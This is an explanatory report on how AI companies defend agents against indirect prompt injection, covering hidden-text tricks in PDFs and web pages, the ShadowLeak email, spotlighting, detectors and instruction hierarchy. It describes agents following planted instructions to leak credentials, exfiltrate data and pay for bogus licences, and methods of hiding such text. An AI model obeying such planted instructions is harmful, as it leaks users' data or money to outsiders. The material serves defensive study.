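# How AI companies keep untrusted documents from triggering harmful actions: sanitisation, sandboxing, permissions and confirmation compared

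## How a document can redirect an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It reads a file or searches a mailbox, then uses the result to choose its next step. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot) and Meta (Llama) all offer products or models that can work this way. People use them to sort email, summarise documents and write software, and increasingly to send messages and pay for things. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can put instructions in a web page, email or PDF in the hope that an agent will follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. No company can fully prevent it, so developers use several partial controls to keep documents from triggering harmful actions.

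An accounts clerk might receive a supplier's invoice as a PDF and ask an AI assistant to summarise it. The visible page lists the goods, the total and the due date, but the file also contains a line of white text on a white background. This hidden text instructs any AI reading the invoice to find the company's bank details and email them to an outside address. Whether the details leave the company depends on what the assistant can do after reading the file and what safeguards are in place.

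### From a request to an action

A language model only produces text. For anything else to happen, some other program has to read that text and act on it. The arrangement in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, is typical. In the invoice case it would run like this:

1. The application sends the model the product's standing instructions, the clerk's request and a list of tools, with the inputs each tool takes.
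2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool ("read file") and fills in its inputs (the name of the PDF).
3. The application runs the tool, which opens the PDF and extracts its text.
4. The application sends the model everything again, the original messages and the model's own reply, with the text of the invoice added at the end.
5. The model writes its summary and the loop stops, or it replies with another tool call and the application goes back to step 3.

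Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." To send an email, for example, the model outputs a request and ordinary software carries it out. That software can check the request first or refuse it. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The application then usually learns of a call only after it has happened, so Anthropic has to do any checking beforehand.

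The problem starts at step 4. Some of an agent's inputs are more trustworthy than others: the standing instructions come from the developer and the request from the user, but the result of a tool call may contain anything. All of them are placed in a single context, the text from which the model generates its next words. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, attributes the vulnerability to this mixing. Separators mark where one input ends and the next begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the text after a separator as information rather than instructions. In Anthropic's interface, the invoice text is even returned inside a user message, though in a block that identifies it as a tool result.

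Database programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. They solved it with a kind of query that keeps commands and data apart, so the database never runs data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the preceding text, whoever wrote it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly, and warns against relying on filters for known phrases, since an attacker can always find new wording.

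An AI agent can follow instructions on an invoice even if they are printed in white type. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving an algebra quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One version of the PDF contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants solved it, although their answers noted something peculiar about the document. Because an extra algebra problem is harmless, the test is weak evidence on whether either model would have emailed anyone's bank details, but it shows that a model can read text that a person checking the page cannot see.

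### What counts as indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first researchers mostly had in mind people attacking a chatbot they were using themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the prompt. At the time, Bing Chat could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. The researchers found that instructions on the page, even ones the user could not see, could steer the chatbot. They also described, as a possibility, an assistant that reads an email, gathers personal data and sends it off, much as in the invoice case.

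Untrusted content is any text, image or file that reaches the model from someone other than the user or the developer. The label refers only to where the content came from, so an honest supplier's invoice is also untrusted. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in untrusted content to make an agent do something its user did not ask for.

This differs from a user wording a request cleverly to get round a chatbot's rules, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, lists as direct injection. That user starts with the access the chatbot already gives them. The person who hid the line in the invoice has no login at the clerk's company and uses the clerk's access.

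The line between direct and indirect injection is less clear when the user pastes in the malicious prompt. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the colleague ran it in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt's setup steps included a request to send stored credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* classifies this as a direct injection because the prompt came through the user, whereas Greshake and colleagues had listed copied-and-pasted prompts as an indirect method. A defence that compares an action with the user's request will not catch this attack, because the request to send the credentials was in the prompt the user submitted.

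Malware also differs in that an infected file carries code that runs on the victim's computer, and antivirus software looks for that code. The line in the invoice is plain English, so the PDF opens normally and can pass a virus scan. The harm comes later, through the assistant's legitimate tools. Anthropic gives the example of a README, the introductory text file of a software project, which can pass malware checks and still bring planted instructions into the model's context. If the attack works, the action is logged as authorised and successful.

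A single email can target both a person and their AI assistant. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing email with a locked attachment for the person, leading to malware or stolen passwords, and hidden text for the assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary of the inbox.

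### From crude commands to office correspondence

OpenAI wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to a significant degree. Google scanned archived copies of the public web and counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, and some of the injections found were pranks.

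Some injected instructions are meant to obtain money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a live website that posed as software documentation and directed coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a bogus licence key. When the security company Zscaler tested the site on 26 models, four paid. Ordinary documents also contain hidden instructions, usually to make their authors look good. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study of 196,682 résumés that found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of them. It also cites a Connecticut court filing from July 2026 that contained a message to AI readers in three-point white type.

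Crude commands are easier to defend against than instructions hidden in an ordinary-looking message. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that looks like a routine follow-up between colleagues, with a greeting, a mention of last week's meeting and a list of action items about a restructuring. The email also contains instructions that would have sent an employee's name and address to an outsider. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

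The email comes from a case that the security company Radware found and named. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports a 100% success rate in the company's own repeated tests. Neither company gives the number of runs, and Radware had several working variants, so the gap between the two figures may not mean much. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, so neither figure describes the current product.

OpenAI concluded from such cases that the effective attacks had come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving something away. A filter that sorts incoming text into safe and malicious will usually miss an email like this one, because detecting it is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer's systems cap refunds to limit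 how much the worker can give away.

### Sources and sinks

To decide where such caps belong, OpenAI borrows source and sink analysis from older security engineering. A source is where an attacker can influence the agent. A sink is a capability that does harm when so influenced. An attack needs both, which means that a developer who cannot make the source safe can still work on the sink. For the clerk's assistant, supposing that it also has access to the company mailbox, a shared drive, the web and the accounting system, the analysis might come out as follows:

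- Sources: the PDF, including text that does not show on the page; any other email the assistant opens for context; files on the shared drive that outsiders can edit; web pages.
- Private data within reach: the company's bank details, other suppliers' account numbers, old correspondence, and whatever the clerk typed earlier in the same conversation.
- Sinks: sending an email, opening a web address (which can itself carry data out), sharing a file, changing a supplier's payment details, making a payment.

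A document can make an agent leak what the user told it earlier in the conversation, a risk that is easy to overlook. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one of the company's standard tests, in which a fictitious user mentions private information, such as a passport number, and then asks the agent to summarise the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent only gives the user a summary.

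All the sinks on the list are privileged actions, tool calls that can disclose, change, delete or spend something the user cares about. Summarising an invoice requires none of them. If the assistant cannot send anything out, the hidden line achieves nothing even when the model follows it, and Forcepoint's researchers accordingly rate a browser AI that can only summarise as low-risk. Some risk remains, however. Infosecurity Magazine also relays a real example from Barracuda in which hidden text in an invoice email directed the summarising AI to add a fake priority item about changing a vendor's payment details. This attack needs no tool call or data leak, because it relies on the employee to read the summary and wire the money.

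### Where a control can sit, and who can put it there

Between the invoice and the outgoing email there are six places for a control.

| Place | What a control does there in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Document | Software strips hidden text from the PDF before the model reads it. |
| Model | Training, or a separate detector, makes it less likely that the model follows the line. |
| Environment | A sandbox keeps the agent's code away from files and programs outside a fixed boundary. |
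| Permissions | The assistant has no right to open bank records or send email while it summarises. |
| Outbound traffic | A rule enforced outside the model blocks network requests to unapproved destinations. |
| Approval | The clerk sees the outgoing email and must agree before it leaves. |

Training and detectors make it less likely that a document will redirect an agent, while a sandbox or a withheld permission, if built correctly, limits what the agent can do regardless of what the model has read. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first kind of defence probabilistic and the second deterministic, and advises against relying on detection alone. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that even a well-trained model can be attacked through a badly configured harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

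No single party controls all six places. The model developer trains the model. The product developer builds the application around it, chooses the tools and writes the code that runs each tool call. The deployer is the organisation that uses the application, here the clerk's employer, and it decides whether the assistant may open the accounts mailbox at all. The user is the clerk. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, lists nearly the same four parties in its value chain, plus tool suppliers.

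The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, assigns responsibility in a comparable case, where a chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility, the application developer for the missing input checks and access limits, and the deploying organisation for the choice of which data the chatbot could reach. One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and also builds Claude Code, and an employer that builds its own invoice assistant on another company's model is both application developer and deployer.

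The clerk has the fewest ways to prevent an attack. OpenAI advises users to limit an agent's access to what the task needs, read confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions, because a broad request such as dealing with an inbox makes it easier for planted instructions to redirect the agent. But "Summarise this invoice" can hardly be made more specific, and the request in Google's test is just as narrow.

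## Cleaning a document before the model reads it

A developer's first chance to stop the hidden line in the clerk's invoice is before the model reads it. Input sanitisation means removing or rewriting parts of a document beforehand, using fixed rules. One rule might delete text that matches the colour of its background, and another might replace each web link with its visible wording. The rules run the same way on every file, without analysing what a sentence is for.

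People sometimes also use "sanitisation" to mean detection or marking. A detector estimates whether a passage is a planted instruction, and it can miss real ones or flag harmless text. Marking keeps all the text but labels it as outside material, in the hope that the model will treat it as information rather than instructions. Some tools fall between these categories. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a filter that returns a cleaned copy of the document, as a sanitiser would. But the filter is itself a language model, so an attacker can address instructions to it. Hand-written attacks of that kind succeeded less than 1% of the time in the paper's tests.

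### What a page shows and what software extracts

A PDF stores each character as a code. The font turns the code into a shape on the page, and a separate table turns the same code into a letter that software can search, copy or read aloud. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard does not require the shape and the letter to match. An invoice could therefore display one total while software extracts another, even if nothing on the page is hidden.

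Most tricks are simpler than that. An attacker can put text in any of these places:

- On the page but out of sight: white on white, transparent, shrunk to almost nothing, covered by a box, or positioned beyond the paper's edge.
- In a layer of the PDF that the viewer has switched off.
- In a comment in a web page's source code, or in the alternative text that describes an image to people who use screen readers.
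- In metadata, such as a file's title or keywords.
- In Unicode characters that have no printed form.

White text is an old trick that, according to Search Engine Journal, was used to manipulate search rankings 25 years ago. It also works in documents that don't arrive by email. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity, in which someone shared a Google Doc containing white text in size one. ChatGPT, which was connected to the victim's Google Drive, read the text and searched the victim's files.

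To find out how much of this material gets through, Liu and Ming built test PDFs around 25 mechanisms and ran them through 16 PDF tools. Adobe Acrobat did best, with 9 of the 25 producing text that did not match the page, and PDFium, an open-source engine, did worst with 22. The researchers then gave similar files to seven commercial AI services and asked for summaries or simple facts. Between 12 and 21 of the mechanisms put false content into the answers. When the researchers removed the mechanisms and kept the rest of each file, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

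The text planted in these tests contained only harmless claims and altered answers. The results show that hidden content reaches models and that models often report it as fact, but the tests did not measure how often a model would obey a hidden command.

### Four ways to clean a file

The obvious remedy is to strip hidden text. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor for AI applications, advertises filters that do this. In Liu and Ming's tests, it removed text of near-zero size and text in switched-off layers, but it missed transparent text, text beyond the page edge and white text on a white background, the trick used in the clerk's invoice. Kimi, a Chinese AI service, tended to drop whole hidden paragraphs but often accepted a few hidden characters added to the end of a visible code. On an invoice, this could be serious if the code is a reference or account number.

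Stricter rules can damage or block harmless documents. A scanned invoice often has an invisible text layer over the picture of the page that makes it searchable, and a rule that deletes all invisible text would leave the extractor with no text. Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that flags suspicious structures without deleting anything. It raised a high-confidence warning about fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. The researchers inspected 30 of these warnings and found only harmless causes, mostly side effects of the typesetting software that academics use. They recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a closer look, since a company that blocked every flagged file would reject about one paper in fifteen.

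A second method ignores the PDF's stored text. The software renders each page as an image, which the model or a text-recognition program (OCR) then reads. White text on a white background is then invisible to the model, as it is to the clerk. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against mismatches between the visible page and the stored text, provided that the service uses it consistently. Google's Gemini web chat appeared to work this way for documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, in which none of the 25 mechanisms succeeded. At 120 pages, 21 succeeded, and the user got no notice that the service had changed its method.

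OCR's slowness may explain the switch. It took over 20 seconds per PDF on the researchers' computer, while their scanner took less than a third of a second. Page images also use more of the model's tokens. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, a guide for developers, a three-page PDF on Amazon's Bedrock service uses about 1,000 tokens as text alone and about 7,000 when the model also sees the pages. Working from images also discards descriptions added for blind readers, and OCR can misread small print. It may also pick up lettering too faint for a person to see, so *PhantomLint* (2025), which finds hidden text by comparing the extracted words with what OCR reads off the page, blurs low-contrast areas first.

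Flattening a file means converting it to a simpler format, usually plain text. This removes macros, scripts and layers, along with charts and table layouts that an honest user may need. It can also make the invoice harder to check, because plain text has no colour and the white line ends up looking like the lines around it. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) studied this loss using 29,322 generated PDFs, some of them invoices. A detector that used both the PDF's structure and its text classified 95.9% of a balanced test set correctly, while an existing classifier that received only the extracted text missed many of the injections. Since a program generated all the files, the 95.9% is a poor guide to performance on real invoices, and the paper does not claim broad robustness. A developer who wants to look for hidden text should still do so before flattening the file.

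The last method removes active links and remote images. This makes it harder to lead a user to a malicious site and blocks one way of stealing data, because a request for a remote image can carry private information in its address. The clerk may lose the supplier's logo and the link to its payment portal, which is inconvenient but seldom stops the model from summarising the document.

### A quiz and a page about bins

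Two small experiments from late 2026 examined how hidden text affected a model's answer. Howard's algebra quiz had two versions that looked identical on the page, but one contained an invisible sixth problem. Claude and Codex each received both versions in fresh sessions, with the same neutral request for a complete answer sheet. Neither assistant added a sixth answer to the clean version.

Besides the extra problem, the altered version's invisible text contained instructions for AI readers to name their provider and version, a request for a cryptographic signature and a phrase from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly responded to these additions. Codex wrote that it was treating notes directed at AI as content and not as instructions, and then solved the hidden problem. Both assistants seem to have been much more likely to ignore text that addressed them as machines than text that looked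 like part of the homework. Howard had no control over how either assistant processed the PDF and ran each version only once per assistant. The evidence is therefore limited to four answer sheets.

In a harsher test in September, Adrian Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026). The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email out configuration files, start another agent and tell the user that a £52 subscription was free. Saxton put each one in a different place: a code comment, a block that the page's styling stopped from displaying, white text, an image's alternative text, a one-pixel element and a visible note.

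Text extraction removed two of the six, the comment and the alternative text, but only by accident. The extractor keeps whatever the page's code stores as ordinary text and drops everything else, so it would have dropped a harmless image description too. It also ignores the page's styling, so white text and blocks set not to display came through looking the same as the collection days.

Saxton then asked about the bins through three routes, including an agent that could write files, run commands and send email. Each time the model gave the correct price, listed the four remaining instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents. The test covered one page on one home system, and Saxton does not rely on the result because the next page will be worded differently. Once an agent on that system has read a web page,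 a separate program blocks it from writing, sending or running anything.

### What the companies document

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe much the same process for PDFs that developers send to a model. OpenAI's *File inputs* explains that the software extracts the text, makes an image of each page and sends both to the model. Anthropic does the same, and Google's *Document understanding* says Gemini 3 models receive the embedded text as well as the pages. None of the three describes a step that removes hidden text. Sending both versions helps the model understand charts, but it loses the protection of using images alone, because the extracted text includes the white line. OpenAI's setting for image detail doesn't change the extracted text. A developer who wants the model to see only what is visible would have to convert each page to an image before sending it.

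Liu and Ming measured how this worked in practice for models available in spring 2026. They counted a mechanism as successful if it affected at least one answer.

| Model | Successes out of 25, developer interface | Successes out of 25, web chat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| The same model through Microsoft's Azure | 17 | not tested |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Google Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 (21 at 120 pages) |

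The software around the model seems to matter more than the model. Three Claude models of very different ability failed on the same 15 mechanisms. GPT-5.4 did better on Azure than through OpenAI's interface. The later GPT-5.5 failed on 18 and no longer relayed text that was off the page, tiny or squashed to zero height. OpenAI may therefore do some filtering that *File inputs* does not describe. All these models have since been replaced, and the companies may also have changed their PDF software.

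Meta is hard to compare with the other companies because it releases its Llama models for others to run, so the program that opens the PDF often belongs to someone else. Liu and Ming did not test a Meta service, but they did test Ollama and LM Studio, two applications for running models on a personal computer. Hidden or altered content reached the model's context for 16 of the 25 mechanisms in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. An employer that builds an invoice assistant on Llama has to choose the extractor and do any cleaning itself.

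Google documents more cleaning in its finished products, though most of it happens after the model has read the document. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini does not display images from outside addresses. Google calls this markdown sanitisation, after the simple formatting code that chatbots use for images and links. Gemini also checks links against Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones in its answer with a notice of removal. If the clerk's invoice contained a link to a known phishing site, the summary would leave it out. Neither measure would remove the hidden line about bank details, because it contains no link.

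Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that fixed rules appeal to Google because they are quick to update. The company keeps its link rules in a central policy engine and can block a newly discovered pattern by changing a setting, which is much faster than retraining a model. Such fixes are narrow, but they help while broader ones are being developed.

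### Spotlighting: marking the text instead of removing it

Microsoft (2025) describes no step for stripping hidden text in its account of how it defends against indirect prompt injection. It relies at this stage on careful standing instructions and on spotlighting, a way of marking outside text, which Microsoft also offers to other developers. The idea comes from the company's own researchers. In 2024 Hines, Lopez and colleagues, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, set out three versions. In each, the application tells the model what the marked text will look like and not to obey anything in it. An invoice line that reads "Total due 30 June" would reach the model as follows:

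| Version | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | «Total due 30 June» | An attacker who knows the symbols can type the closing one and carry on "outside" the document. |
| Datamarking | Total^due^30^June | If the marks only replace spaces, an instruction written without spaces gets no marks. |
| Encoding | VG90YWwgZHVlIDMwIEp1bmU= | Weaker models make mistakes when they decode the text. |

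The encoding in the last row is base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits. A simple letter-swapping cipher would be less safe, because an attacker could write gibberish that the application would turn into a readable command.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, the attack worked more than half the time. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. In a question-answering task, the success rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not measurably worsen the model's work, but encoding badly impaired GPT-3.5 Turbo, though it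 left GPT-4 largely unaffected.

These results come from testing 2023 models against one crude, fixed attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested spotlighting, apparently the delimiter version, against people who could adapt their attacks. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the participants found 265 successful attacks.

Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters from the start, because an attacker can learn the symbols from a leaked prompt. Researchers still test them, and *RAISED* (2026) uses the fixed symbols from the table. Choosing new delimiters at random for every document is an improvement, because an attacker cannot forge them in advance. Microsoft describes random delimiters in its 2025 account, and *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a report on a public contest to attack an email assistant, combined them with a random string in place of each space. The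 model can still read a marked instruction and follow it, so Microsoft classes spotlighting as a defence that only lowers the odds of a successful attack.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. To search a supplier database, for example, the programmer writes a command with a gap for the supplier's name, and the application sends the user's text separately to fill the gap. If someone types a command to delete all the records, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name and finds none.

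It would be convenient to do the same with an invoice. David C argues that the comparison is dangerous, because the cure depends on features of databases that language models lack:

1. A database treats commands and data differently. It carries out a command, and it stores data or compares it with other data. A language model has no such difference in treatment for the clerk's request and the supplier's small print.
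2. The programmer can fix the boundary so that no input can move it. The gap in a parameterised query remains a gap whatever anyone types there. In a prompt, the boundary is a label or a form of words that the model has learned to respect, usually.
3. The protection covers every possible input, so nobody has to anticipate the attacker's wording. Marking and training try to overlay a distinction that the model does not have built in, and they work more often on some wordings than on others.

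A supplier's name should never change what a database query does, but the clerk gives the model an invoice so that it will affect the output. Microsoft observes that this is the reason for including any text at all. Honest invoices are also full of instructions, such as to pay by a certain date, quote a reference number or use a new postal address, and a summary that left them out would be useless. Hines and colleagues warn of accidental injections, in which a model carries out an instruction that an honest author wrote for a human reader.

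Hines and colleagues prefer to compare the problem to old telephone networks, which sent their control tones down the same line as the callers' voices. Hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. The phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel for instructions, and the researchers see no straightforward way to add one.

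David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy" that acts with the clerk's authority and that an outsider may persuade to use that authority for someone else. On this view, the developer has to reduce both the chance of that happening and the damage when it does. Cleaning can help reduce the chance.

### A polite request in plain sight

The limits of cleaning are clearest when the attacker doesn't hide the instruction. For example, the invoice might have a sentence below the payment terms, in the same black type as everything else, that politely asks the recipient to confirm the company's bank details by email for the supplier's records. The email address it gives belongs to the attacker.

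A filter for hidden text does not remove the sentence, and converting the document to an image or plain text preserves it. There is no link to remove, only an address like those on most invoices. A rule could delete any sentence that mentions bank details, but it would also delete the supplier's own account number, and the clerk might be unable to pay. The visible note to AI assistants on Saxton's page was a similar case, and it reached the model intact.

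Marking does little better. *PARSE* (2026), which deals with AI agents that read professional documents, notes that spotlighting gives the model no useful signal when a planted passage imitates the document around it. The whole invoice carries the same marks, so they don't distinguish the planted sentence from the rest. Some developers have a model paraphrase a document first to break up an attacker's formatting, but a faithful paraphrase would still contain an attacker's polite request. Paraphrasing also changes genuine wording that the clerk may need exactly, such as the terms of payment.

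Cleaning forces the attacker to put the request where the clerk could notice it, but a clerk who asked for a summary may never look at the page.

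## Detectors and training that help a model ignore planted instructions

Fixed rules miss a planted instruction written as a polite request in ordinary black type because its form isn't unusual. Software has to estimate the request's purpose to catch it. Developers can add a detector to do this or train the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions. The large companies mostly do both, and both methods depend on a model that is sometimes wrong.

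### What happens after an alarm

A detector only produces a score or a yes-or-no answer. The product developer decides what happens next, and the companies have made different choices.

| Detector | What it reads | What follows an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Tool results, such as a web page or email Claude has just opened | Claude receives a warning about the content |
| Google's content classifiers | Emails and files that a user asks Gemini about | Gemini leaves out the suspicious items, or blocks the request if all of them are suspicious |
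| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | The user's prompt and tool results | The application blocks the content or only records the alarm |
| Microsoft Defender for Office 365 | Email on its way to a mailbox | The email goes into quarantine |
| Meta's PromptGuard 2 | The user's prompt and tool results | The agent never receives the page |
| Meta's AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning and actions | The agent stops |

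Anthropic uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and its response is the mildest. When the probe flags content, a warning tells Claude to treat it with suspicion and check with the user if necessary, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's announcement about its browser extension. The invoice stays in the context, so a false alarm may only lead Claude to ask the clerk an unnecessary question, but Claude may also follow a real attack despite the warning. Microsoft's researchers have a similar tool, TaskTracker, that also uses a model's internal activity, but Microsoft lists it under research.

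Google removes the document instead. If the clerk asks about ten invoices and one looks hostile, Gemini summarises the other nine. According to Google's guidance for administrators, the user then sees a notice that Gemini excluded some content for security reasons. After a false alarm, an honest supplier's invoice is missing from the summary, and a clerk who overlooks the notice may pay it late.

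Developers choose what happens when Prompt Shields flags content. In "block" mode it stops the content, and in "annotate" mode it reports the detection but lets the content through. Microsoft suggests switching to "annotate" if there are too many false alarms. In that mode, the detector gives no protection unless the developer has written code that acts on its reports.

Defender acts earlier, before Copilot can find the email. It treats a planted instruction as high-confidence phishing. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that the protection is on by default for customers with the more expensive Plan 2. Accounts departments often receive invoices in a shared mailbox, which Copilot can read if the clerk has access to it. Office 365 IT Pros reasons that any shared mailbox that receives outside email also needs a Plan 2 licence.

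### Meta's two detectors

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a free set of detectors that Meta uses in its own products. One of them, PromptGuard 2, is a small, fast classifier that looks for blatant tricks, such as a command to ignore all previous instructions or text formatted to look like a system message. The first PromptGuard tried to catch any attempt to change an agent's goal. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted, so Meta narrowed the second version.

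AlignmentCheck is a larger language model that compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. PromptGuard 2 would probably miss a polite request for bank details, but AlignmentCheck might detect that an assistant asked to summarise an invoice has started looking for account numbers.

Meta tested the pair on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks in which some of the tool results contain planted instructions.

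| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Together the detectors stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked. They also stopped about one in ten of the tasks the agents would have completed, nearly all because of AlignmentCheck.

The test was easy in some respects. Meta ran the detectors on existing recordings of ten models, all facing the same style of attack, so no attacker could adapt to the defence. An attack counted as stopped if either detector raised an alarm at any point in the recording. This apparently included alarms raised after the harmful step, which would be too late to prevent it in a live product.

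### A million documents

Error rates that look small can cause a lot of trouble when attacks are rare. In one of Meta's tests, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks while raising false alarms on 1% of harmless text. Its predecessor caught only 21.2% at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a company runs the newer version on a million documents, of which 100 are hostile:

- It catches 97.5% of the 100 hostile documents, or about 98.
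- It misses the other two or three.
- It raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 honest documents, or 9,999.
- The share of alarms that are real is 97.5 ÷ (97.5 + 9,999), or just under 1%.

Someone checking the alarms by hand would open about 100 harmless documents for every one with planted instructions. Even a perfect catch rate would hardly change that ratio. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

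The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. In the study that Search Engine Journal cites, roughly 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions. If 1% of the documents are hostile, the same detector raises 9,750 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, and misses 250 hostile documents.

The calculation favours the detector, because Meta measured those rates on English jailbreaks of the kind people type into a chatbot. AlignmentCheck, which handles subtler attacks, caught just over 80% of attacks in Meta's own test, with a false-alarm rate just under 4%. At that rate, a million tasks could produce nearly 40,000 false alarms.

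With numbers like these, a company can have an alarm trigger a warning to the model, but quarantining 10,000 harmless documents probably isn't practical. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from scanning. That reduces false alarms, but if an attacker breaks into a trusted supplier's mailbox, the documents they send from it will also go unscanned.

### Spotting a lie without the context

The ShadowLeak email illustrates OpenAI's objection that input "firewalls" would have to spot a lie. The email stated that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles. Whether that was true depends on what the employee and the company had agreed, and a detector that reads only the email does not have that information.

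Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which claimed some authority in one version (for example, that company policy had pre-authorised the assistant to reply) and made no such claim in the other. They measured how well Meta's detectors could tell the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The first PromptGuard scored 0.43 and PromptGuard 2 scored 0.59. The test is a little unfair to PromptGuard 2, which Meta had deliberately restricted to blatant tricks, but it shows how much such a detector misses.

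Detectors are still worth running. Many of the injections that Google and Forcepoint found on the public web were crude, and a classifier that needs little compute can remove a lot of those. A detector can also judge the agent's behaviour instead of the document. Google DeepMind tried a classifier that saw the user's request and the model's response but not the untrusted text, so an attacker's story in that text could not mislead it. An email containing bank details is an odd response to "Summarise this invoice" whether or not the story is true. The method is weaker when the request is broad, because almost any action might fit "deal with my invoices".

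OpenAI's objection applies only to filters on incoming text. OpenAI credits training with stopping most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of.

### Ranking instructions by their source

One aim of this training is to teach a model which instructions take priority. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) call this ranking an instruction hierarchy, with system instructions first, followed by the developer's, the user's and finally any in a tool result. If the clerk asks for a summary and the invoice contains an instruction to send an email, the model should follow the clerk's request.

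The hierarchy applies when instructions conflict. When OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that they did not want models to refuse every instruction in untrusted text. The model should consider whether the instruction supports the user's goal, as an honest supplier's payment instructions do.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI explain why it is hard to teach a model which instructions to follow. A model may fail a test because it ranked the instructions wrongly or because it couldn't follow them at all. Real conflicts between instructions can be subtle, and a model can score well by refusing too much. The researchers built a set of training exercises to avoid these problems and generated new attacks during training. The average score of a small model, GPT-5 Mini, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from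 6.6% to 0.7%.

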